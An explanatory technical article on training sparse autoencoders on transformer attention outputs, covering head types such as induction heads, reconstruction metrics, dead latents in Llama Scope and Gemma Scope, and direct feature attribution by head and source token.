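# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and features that depend on which token is attended

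## How attention moves information and what a sparse autoencoder does with it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of those directions match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have trained SAEs on several parts of language models, including the attention layer, which carries information from one place in a text to another. SAEs trained on the attention layer's output have a problem specific to them.

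The texts "The chalk board was dusty, so she put down the chalk" and "The floor was dusty, so she put down the chalk" end in the same word, but only the first contains an earlier "chalk board". A model that completes repeated phrases will therefore give "board" a higher probability as the next word in the first text. A unit that an SAE has learned from the attention output can fire on the final "chalk" in the first text but not in the second. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a unit of this sort in a small two-layer model. The information that distinguishes the two cases comes from several words earlier and reaches the final position only because attention moves it there. It is unclear whether such a unit is a feature of the current word, the earlier word, or some relation between them.

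### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

The language models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every position predict the next token. The model converts each token into a vector, the embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to through linear maps. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

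Each block of the model contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes the residual stream at each position separately, so only the attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

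### One attention head, step by step

The destination, $i$, is the position whose output is under study. A source, $j$, is any position the head can read from, including all earlier positions and the destination itself. With $x_j$ as the residual stream at position $j$, a head does the following.

1. It computes a query at the destination, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key at every source, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
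2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one across the sources. The weights form the attention pattern.
3. It computes a value vector at every source, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the values according to the pattern: $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. This is the head's z vector.
4. It multiplies the z vector by an output matrix and adds the result, $W_O z_i$, to the residual stream at the destination.

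Suppose a head at the final "chalk" puts a weight of 0.9 on "board" and 0.1 on the first word of the text. Its z vector is then 0.9 times the value vector at "board" plus 0.1 times the value vector at the first word. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads together.

The query and key weights, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determine where the head attends. The value and output weights, which they call the OV circuit, determine what it moves. They illustrate the split with a mistake it causes in small models. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit can make "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay", but a single head cannot pair each preposition with the right noun.

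The split also lets researchers run the model once, record every attention pattern, and treat those patterns as constants. A head's output is then a linear function of the residual stream at its sources, so it can be written as a sum with one term per source. Fixing the patterns leaves routing, the choice of sources, out of the analysis.

### Heads that researchers have named

The chalk board example needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head at "board" attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that this token was "chalk". In the later layer, a head at the second "chalk" produces a query that matches that information, so it attends to "board" and its output raises the logit of "board". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, one layer would not be enough, because before the first layer "board" and the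 second "chalk" share no information that a query and key could match on.

The later head is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines this type by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which rule out heads that have only memorised common phrases. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises the logit of the attended token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind that copies whole words of several tokens. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

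*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes several other types of head, found by studying one task, indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 26 heads mainly responsible for this behavior include duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads (the S stands for the subject, John). *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) each describe one more type.

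| Head type | Where it attends | What its output does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token just before the current one | records that token at the current position |
| Induction | the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | raises that token's logit |
| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the current token | marks the current token as a repeat |
| S-inhibition | the second mention of the repeated name | reduces the name mover heads' attention to that name |
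| Name mover | earlier names in the sentence | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Successor | a member of an ordered series, such as "Monday" | raises the logit of the next member, "Tuesday" |
| Copy suppression | an earlier token that the preceding layers already predict as the next one | lowers that token's logit |

These names describe what a head does on the texts that someone chose to study, and the head can do something else on other texts. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in their circuit, but there the heads' output signalled that a name was a repeat and pointed to its first mention. Gould and colleagues report that successor heads also perform tasks unrelated to counting upwards. The best example of a head with a single job is probably the copy suppression head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's 144 heads, which McDougall and colleagues spent a whole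 paper studying. They removed everything from its output except what copy suppression would predict, and the remainder still reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

### Sparse autoencoders

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The word first described single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

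One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 100 dimensions has at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more than 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up some interference from others. This can still work if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input, because the interference is then usually small. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that even perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

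An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by finding the directions. It has two layers. The encoder computes an activation for each learned unit,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector at one position, $w_i$ is the unit's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the units that fired,

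$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the unit's decoder direction, usually of length one, and $b$ is a constant vector. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE misses.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations $f_i(x)$. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so each vector is represented as a sum of a few directions. The SAE has many more units than $x$ has dimensions, so separate features can have separate units. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on an MLP layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million units on the residual stream of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and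 fewer than 300 units were active on an average token.

An SAE of this kind receives one vector at a time. It has no access to the text, other positions or attention patterns, and its training doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the vector. If one of its units tracks an earlier "chalk board", that information was already present in the vector at the final position. If changing the unit's activation alters the model's predictions in the expected way, that is independent evidence, because the SAE wasn't trained to produce this effect.

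### Latents and features

Many papers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for what that unit is supposed to have found. Here, a latent is one learned unit, with its encoder direction, decoder direction and activation at each position, and a feature is a property that the model itself represents. We can count and inspect latents, but the claim that a given latent corresponds to a feature is a hypothesis.

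The hypothesis can fail in several ways. Shi and colleagues list cases in which an SAE splits one feature of the network into several latents, and they stress that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers can't check the latents against them directly. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Their best reason for leaning towards real features was that the same latents reappeared elsewhere. In a second model trained from a different random start, the closest match to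 their Arabic-script latent had activations that correlated with the original's at 0.91.

### Measuring and intervening

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE works. L0 is the average number of latents active at one position, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's prediction quality remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Setting the activation to zero scores 0%, and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with the activation zeroed and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80%.

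Researchers test whether a head or a latent matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over a set of texts. Wang and colleagues prefer the average because later layers may rely on a component's typical output as a constant, in which case zeroing it disturbs more than the information under study. Patching replaces an activation with the same component's activation on a different text. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the replacement to chosen routes through the model, so that researchers can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

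### What the attention output isolates

Latents on both attention outputs and the residual stream can depend on context. For example, a residual-stream latent that fires on "bridge" in mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not of other bridges, must depend on the neighbouring words. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream at a position often holds information about other tokens. The residual stream is the sum of the current token's embedding and the output of every layer so far, including MLPs that have transformed information brought in by earlier attention layers. A latent that reads from this sum can draw on any part of it, and the ReLU or similar function inside each MLP prevents a simple linear calculation of where the information came from.

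The attention output contains only the information that one layer's heads have gathered. Each z vector is a weighted sum over source positions, with weights given by the attention pattern. Before the ReLU, a latent's activation is linear in the z vectors apart from a bias, so that linear part divides exactly into contributions from each head and source position. In the chalk board text, a researcher can calculate how much of the latent's pre-ReLU activation came from the position of "board" and through which head.

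The trace leads back to a position, where the residual stream can hold information about earlier words as well as the word at that position. By the time the later head reads from "board", the residual stream there already contains the information that "chalk" came before. A head can also attend to the same position it writes to, so some of the attention output may not have moved between positions.

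Treating the attention pattern as frozen creates a harder problem. In the standard account of induction, attention moves mainly the identity of "board" to the final position. The prediction makes sense because the current word is the same one that preceded "board" earlier, but the QK circuit uses that match to determine which position gets the weight. Kissane and colleagues say that their SAEs leave the QK circuits unexplained. Part of the meaning of a latent that appears to represent "this word came before 'board' earlier" may therefore come from a computation that the SAE never receives as input.

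## Training sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and measuring their reconstructions

Researchers can train a separate SAE on each attention head's z vector, or one SAE on the concatenated z vectors of all the heads in a layer. They can also multiply the concatenated vector by the layer's output matrix and train on the result, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each z vector has 64 entries, so the concatenated vector for a layer's 12 heads has 768, the same number as the residual stream.

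Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the joined vector, which they call concatenated z. They decided against one SAE per head because a feature may exist only as a combination of several heads' outputs, and an SAE trained on one head would capture only a fragment of it. They also rejected the layer output, which adds the heads together. In concatenated z, each head keeps its own block of 64 entries, so a latent's decoder direction shows roughly how much of the latent belongs to each head.

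### Whether the two vectors give the same latents

The layer output is a linear transformation of concatenated z. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in both but did not train SAEs on the layer output to check.

The expectation is right about what an SAE can represent. Let $z$ be the concatenated vector, $W_O$ the full output matrix for all heads, and $\hat{z} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$ the SAE's reconstruction. Multiplying by the output matrix gives

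$$W_O \hat{z} = W_O b + \sum_i f_i \, W_O d_i .$$

The same latents, with the same activations, now describe the layer output, and $W_O d_i$ replaces each decoder direction $d_i$. If $W_O$ is invertible, the encoder can be rewritten in the same way.

Training an SAE on the layer output instead of $z$ changes the loss. A reconstruction error $e = z - \hat{z}$ adds $\|e\|^2$ to the loss before the output matrix and $\|W_O e\|^2$ after it. The two losses rank errors in the same order only if the matrix stretches every direction equally. Suppose it leaves vectors along one direction unchanged and shrinks those along another to a tenth of their length. An error of size 1 along either direction adds 1 to the loss when the SAE is trained on $z$, but an error along the second adds only 0.01 when it is trained on the layer output. The sparsity penalty on a latent for that second direction falls only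 to a tenth, because the penalty is proportional to the activation and the reconstruction loss to its square. With the same penalty coefficient, an SAE trained on the layer output is therefore more likely to leave that direction out.

Real output matrices stretch some directions much more than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) splits the variance of the layer output along each direction into the variance of the $z$ vectors and the stretching by the output matrix. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the matrix squeezed the $z$ vectors into a smaller space than they had occupied. An SAE trained on $z$ therefore uses some of its latents for variation that barely reaches the rest of the model.

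So the claim that both vectors yield the same latents is plausible for features that the matrix passes on at full strength, but doubtful for the others. Testing this properly would require training an autoencoder on each vector at the same layer and matching their latents. Concatenated z is still more convenient for tracing a latent back to heads and source tokens.

### The 2024 recipe and its results

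Between January and June 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on GELU-2L (the two-layer model with the "board" latent), all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The SAEs for GELU-2L and Gemma-2B had 16,384 latents. Those for GPT-2 Small had 24,576, except at layers 5 and 7, where they had 49,152. Even the largest SAEs had slightly fewer latents than the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

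The method was similar to the one Bricken and colleagues used on an MLP. The researchers ran each model on ordinary text (with 20% code for GELU-2L) and collected hundreds of millions to billions of activation vectors. They shuffled the vectors because those from the same text are similar, and training on them consecutively works poorly. Every text was 128 tokens long. This limit matters more for attention than for an MLP because no latent could learn to depend on a source token more than 127 positions back.

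Some latents stop firing early in training. A latent that never fires receives no gradient, which the optimiser needs to update it, so it usually stays dead. For GELU-2L and GPT-2 Small, the researchers used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. After each resampling, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back over 1,000 steps. They trained the Gemma-2B SAE with a different loss function and no resampling. Each SAE trained overnight on a single GPU.

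| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Rated interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
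| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

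Layers count from zero, so layer 1 of GELU-2L is its second and last.

Two of the paper's authors together rated 30 latents per SAE for interpretability. For each latent, they looked at the 20 examples on which it fired most strongly, a sample of weaker activations, the tokens whose logits it raised, and the heads and source tokens that contributed most. They called a latent interpretable if they found a clear explanation for its behaviour, and they describe their bar as fairly high.

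With 30 latents, a rating of 80% is consistent with a true share from 61% to 92%. That is precise enough to distinguish layer 4 from layer 8, but not to rank layers 5, 9 and 10. The 80% average over all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small is more precise because it is based on 360 latents, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. These ranges don't include errors of judgement. The raters worked together, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently, and they had no comparison group, such as latents from an untrained SAE.

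The ratings also exclude dead latents, defined here as those that never fired on 100,000 inputs. In GPT-2 Small, 5% of the latents in the layer 4 SAE were dead, compared with 84% in the layer 11 SAE. The 63% rating for layer 11 therefore applies to only about a sixth of that SAE's latents.

The Gemma-2B SAE recovered less of the loss than any other in the table, even though it used 90 latents per position, more than four times as many as any of the others. It is a single SAE trained with a different loss function, so this result isn't good evidence that the method gets worse with model size. Kissane and colleagues also say that limited compute probably left their SAEs far from the best balance of sparsity and accuracy.

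### What loss recovered can and cannot compare

Loss recovered depends on how much zeroing the activation raises the loss, which differs greatly from site to site. Suppose a model has a normal loss of 3.0, zeroing one attention layer raises it to 3.1, and an SAE's reconstruction of that layer raises it to 3.02. The SAE recovers 80%. Zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so suppose that this raises the loss to 10.0. A residual-stream SAE that raises the loss to 3.5 then recovers about 93%, although it increases the loss 25 times as much as the attention SAE does.

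The same problem affects comparisons between layers. GPT-2 Small's layer 0 scores 99% with only three active latents, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the reconstruction is unusually good or removing the layer is unusually damaging. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the objection that zeroing is too harsh a baseline. They kept zeroing for consistency with earlier work and recommend that others also record the raw losses.

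The raw increase in loss has the opposite bias, making attention SAEs look good partly because any single attention layer matters little. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this as their main measure and found it consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention and MLP SAEs. Their explanation is that one layer contributes a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that layer is a small error in the total.

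A third measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. It was roughly the same at all three sites in Gemma 2. It doesn't depend on the damage from zeroing, but it doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the model's predictions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar quantity but divides by the activation's total squared length. If the activations share a large constant component, an SAE scores better on that measure just by reproducing the constant.

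These measures are useful for comparing SAEs for the same layer of the same model on the same texts. They are much less useful for deciding whether SAEs capture attention outputs better than MLP outputs. They are also all averages, so a good score can hide a large error on a particular task.

### Larger models and open collections

The training penalty grows with the size of each activation, so training makes activations too small even when a perfect reconstruction is available, an effect called shrinkage. If one latent has to reproduce the value 1 and the penalty coefficient is 1, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation, and the minimum is at $f = 0.5$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early improvement, the gated SAE. It uses one calculation to determine which latents fire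 and another to set how strongly, and it penalises only the first.

The researchers tested gated SAEs on concatenated z, among other sites, in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. At every site, gated SAEs gave a better balance of L0 and loss recovered than ordinary ones. In typical settings, they needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Gated training takes up to 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

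Later in 2024, two teams released large collections of trained SAEs that include attention layers. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, uses concatenated $z$ for its attention SAEs. They cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, in sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, in sizes of about 16,000 and 131,000. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 9B model cover only the residual stream, as do its largest SAEs, which have about a million latents. Gemma 2 rescales each attention output by its size after applying the output matrix, so the step from $z$ to the residual stream isn't strictly linear. This weakens the case for identical latents a little further.

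Llama Scope, from a group centred on Fudan University, covers all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs of two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Sixty-four of its 256 SAEs are trained on the attention layers' outputs, taken after the output matrix, so "attention output" means a different vector here than in Gemma Scope.

The two collections also control sparsity differently. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Llama Scope trains with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. After training, Llama Scope replaces TopK with a fixed threshold, so that a latent is no longer set to zero just because other latents have larger activations.

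Gemma Scope reports that in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the attention SAE's reconstruction error rises steeply over the first few tokens and is almost flat after about 100. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because attention layers do more when there is more context. This suggests that training texts of 128 tokens cover most of the range in which reconstruction gets harder on average, though the average might not reflect a rare latent that depends on a name from 800 tokens earlier. Llama Scope used training texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

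### Attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions

He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs without the usual measures for reviving dead latents, because they thought dead latents were rarely a problem in these SAEs. Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with He's, later examined the released SAEs and found many dead latents at every attention layer. They link the problem to the geometry of attention outputs.

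Their measure of dimensionality is called effective rank. From 10 million activation vectors they subtract the mean and then compute the singular values $\sigma_k$, which are proportional to how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

If two directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 2. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4.

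In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096 dimensions, or 62%, while MLP outputs and the residual stream were typically around 90%. In the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, attention outputs had an effective rank of 515 out of 768. One likely reason is that each head can write to only a limited number of dimensions, and if two heads write to some of the same ones, the layer uses fewer dimensions than the sum across its heads.

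The paper describes the contrast as consistent across models and datasets, but its appendix contains exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the residual stream. The attention output also had the higher effective rank in Qwen3-8B on computer code. Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every case in the appendix, so that part of the finding is more secure.

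### Dead latents and a remedy

To test the connection with dead latents, Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They count a latent as dead if it never fires over 10 million tokens, a stricter criterion than the one for GPT-2 Small. These are the results for SAEs with 32,768 latents.

| Layer and activation | Effective rank | Dead at L0 32 | Dead at L0 64 | Dead at L0 128 |
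|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attention SAE has more dead latents than the residual-stream SAE in every pairing, but effective rank can't fully explain how many latents are dead. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of latents are dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. At an L0 of 128, the attention SAE at layer 23 has more dead latents than the one at layer 15, even though the attention outputs at layer 23 have a higher effective rank.

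Many latents probably never receive a gradient because their random starting directions point largely into dimensions where attention outputs hardly vary, which makes their activations too small to rank among the top $k$. To fix this, the researchers find the 768 directions, out of 4,096, along which the activations vary most, and project every latent's random starting direction onto the space they span. They call this active subspace initialization. Training can still move the latents out of that space.

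At layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, the new initialization reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. Using a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. The authors still say it is unresolved whether low rank causes dead latents.

Reconstruction improved much less than the number of live latents did. Squared error fell by about 5%, and the increase in the model's loss shrank from 0.0084 to 0.0078. An existing method, which adds a term to the training loss to revive dead latents, had already cut the number of dead latents to 55 and the loss increase to 0.0080. At layer 7, the existing method left 98 dead latents and the new one left 5,308, although the new one still had lower reconstruction error.

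With about a million latents, the new initialisation alone was not enough to prevent dead latents. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages go stale while a latent is inactive and can cause a harmful jump when it fires again. Wang and colleagues added SparseAdam, which updates a latent's averages and weights only when the latent is active. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

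The new starting directions brought little benefit when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number. Llama Scope used such a schedule, starting with as many active latents as the activation has dimensions, so changing the starting directions would probably not have helped with its dead latents. For these schedules, the authors suggest training first in a smaller space made up of the directions with the most variation, then in the full space once L0 has fallen.

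In a blind rating of interpretability on a five-point scale, with 50 latents from each SAE, 31 scored 4 or 5 with the new start and 30 with the ordinary one. Eight in each group showed no discernible pattern. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the revived latents are less interpretable. The number of live, interpretable latents in an attention SAE therefore depends heavily on how training began, and is a poor estimate of how many features the layer has.

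## Splitting a latent's activation by head and by source token

A latent on concatenated z fires because of the information the layer's heads have moved from the positions they attend to. Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution (DFA) to split the latent's activation into contributions from each head and each source position. DFA is named after direct logit attribution, an older technique that splits a predicted token's logit into contributions from the model's components.

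### Deriving the sum

From here on, $i$ labels a latent, $t$ the destination, $s$ a source position and $h$ a head. Head $h$ at the destination puts an attention weight of $A_h(t,s)$ on source $s$, where its value vector is $v_h(s)$. The latent's pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU, is

$$a_i(t) = b_i + w_i \cdot z(t),$$

where $z(t)$ is the concatenated z vector. If we cut the encoder direction $w_i$ wherever one head's block of $z(t)$ ends and the next begins, we get one slice $w_{i,h}$ per head, and the dot product becomes a sum over heads:

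$$w_i \cdot z(t) = \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot z_h(t).$$

Substituting $z_h(t) = \sum_s A_h(t,s)\, v_h(s)$ for each head's z vector gives

$$a_i(t) = b_i + \sum_h \sum_s A_h(t,s)\,\big(w_{i,h} \cdot v_h(s)\big).$$

Each term is the dot product $w_{i,h} \cdot v_h(s)$ multiplied by an attention weight. The dot product is the amount source $s$ would add to the latent's pre-activation through head $h$ if it received all of that head's attention, and the attention weight scales this amount. The terms form a grid with a row for each head and a column for each source. Summing each row gives DFA by head, and summing each column gives DFA by source position. Both sets of sums add up to the pre-activation minus the bias.

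Kissane and colleagues leave the biases out of their formulas for brevity. Some SAEs subtract a constant vector from the activation before encoding it. This changes $b_i$ but none of the terms in the grid.

DFA also works for SAEs trained on the layer output, such as those in Llama Scope, with $W_{O,h}^{\top} w_i$ replacing the slice $w_{i,h}$, where $W_{O,h}$ is the part of the output matrix that acts on head $h$. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DFA in terms of each head's contribution to the layer output and uses a similar split by token for Lorsa, a sparse replacement for the attention layer introduced in the paper.

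### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two heads and the text has three source positions. Head 1 has the attention pattern (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and its dot products $w_{i,1} \cdot v_1(s)$ at the three sources are (0, 5, 0). Head 2 has the pattern (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and dot products (1, 2, 0). The bias is −1.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
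| Head 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Total by source | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |

The contributions add up to 5, and the bias brings the pre-activation down to 4, which is also the latent's activation.

Head 2 shows why the attention pattern alone is a poor guide to what a latent depends on. The head attends twice as strongly to source 1 as to source 2, but each contributes 0.5. Source 3 gets as much attention as source 2 but contributes nothing.

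In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), an earlier report from the same team, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues added DFA by source position to the web pages they use to inspect latents. Next to each text that activates a latent, the page highlights the source token with the largest contribution. This can distinguish latents that fire in the same places. For example, an induction latent and a duplicate-token latent may both fire on the second occurrence of a word, but the highlighted token is the one after the first occurrence for the induction latent and the first occurrence itself for the duplicate-token latent.

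Highlighting a single token works well for the worked example, since source 2 supplies 4.5 of the 5. It would mislead for a latent that sums small contributions from twenty related words, where the top token might supply a tenth of the total.

Kissane and colleagues run DFA over 10 million tokens to describe a latent across many texts, and report the fraction of variance explained by each head. One way to compute such a fraction is to square each head's contributions, add them up over the dataset and divide by the total for all heads. Squaring discards the signs, so if one head contributes 3 on every text, another contributes −3 and the rest contribute nothing, the first two each score 50% even though their effects on the latent cancel.

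### Head attribution from the weights alone

Kissane and colleagues also use a score that requires no text. It starts from the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, cut into one slice per head in the same way as the encoder direction. The weight-based attribution of latent $i$ to head $h$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all the slices:

$$r_{i,h} = \frac{\|d_{i,h}\|}{\sum_k \|d_{i,k}\|}.$$

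The scores for one latent add up to 1, so in a layer of 12 heads an even spread gives each head about 8%. The formula tends to make latents look more spread out than they are. Suppose a decoder direction of length one has a slice of length 0.9 for one head, and the other 11 slices are equal in length. The large slice has 81% of the squared length, but the others are each about 0.13 long and add up to about 1.45, so the dominant head scores only 0.9 / 2.35, or 38%. A score of 50% or 60% in GPT-2 Small therefore indicates a latent that belongs almost entirely to one head.

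Computing the score requires only the SAE's weights, so a researcher can rank all of a layer's latents for each head without running the model. Kissane and colleagues treat the score as a proxy for how strongly a head writes the latent, but its results can differ from those of DFA.

The weight-based score doesn't depend on the input. In the worked example, DFA attributes 80% of the total to head 1. On another text, the same two heads might contribute 0.5 and 1, which would make head 2 the main contributor, but the weight-based score would be the same for both texts. A head with a large share of the decoder direction may contribute nothing on a particular text because it is attending elsewhere.

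The other difference is that the weight-based score uses the decoder, while DFA uses the encoder. Training does not force the two directions to match. Suppose two heads always write a certain pattern together. The decoder has to reconstruct both blocks of $z$, so both of its slices are large. The encoder only has to detect the pattern, which it can do by reading only one head. The weight-based score would then be 50% for each head, and DFA would assign everything to one. An encoder slice can also have no counterpart in the decoder. For example, the encoder might subtract something it reads from a third head so that the latent stays off when a similar latent should fire.

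DFA better measures what activated the latent in a given text. The weight-based score is closer to a description of which heads' outputs the latent represents, averaged over the SAE's training data.

### The fixed attention pattern

Suppose head 1's attention pattern in the worked example changes to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and every value vector stays the same. Head 1 now contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 instead of 4. Head 2 still contributes 1, so the activation falls from 4 to 0.5.

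DFA breaks down each case correctly. Source 2 contributes 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so comparing the two breakdowns places the whole drop of 3.5 at source 2. But the value vectors at source 2 are the same in both cases. Head 1's pattern changed because the match between the destination's query and the sources' keys changed. The sum has no term for queries or keys, so none of the drop appears as a contribution from the destination's query.

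The chalk board text illustrates the same point in real language. "The chalk board was dusty, so she put down the chalk" differs only in its last word from a version that ends in "pen". Heads cannot read from later positions, so the value vectors at "board" and every other position before the last are identical in the two texts. A latent for "'board' comes next by induction" should fire on the final "chalk" but not on "pen". Apart from what the heads read from the last position itself, the difference between the two activations comes entirely from the attention patterns.

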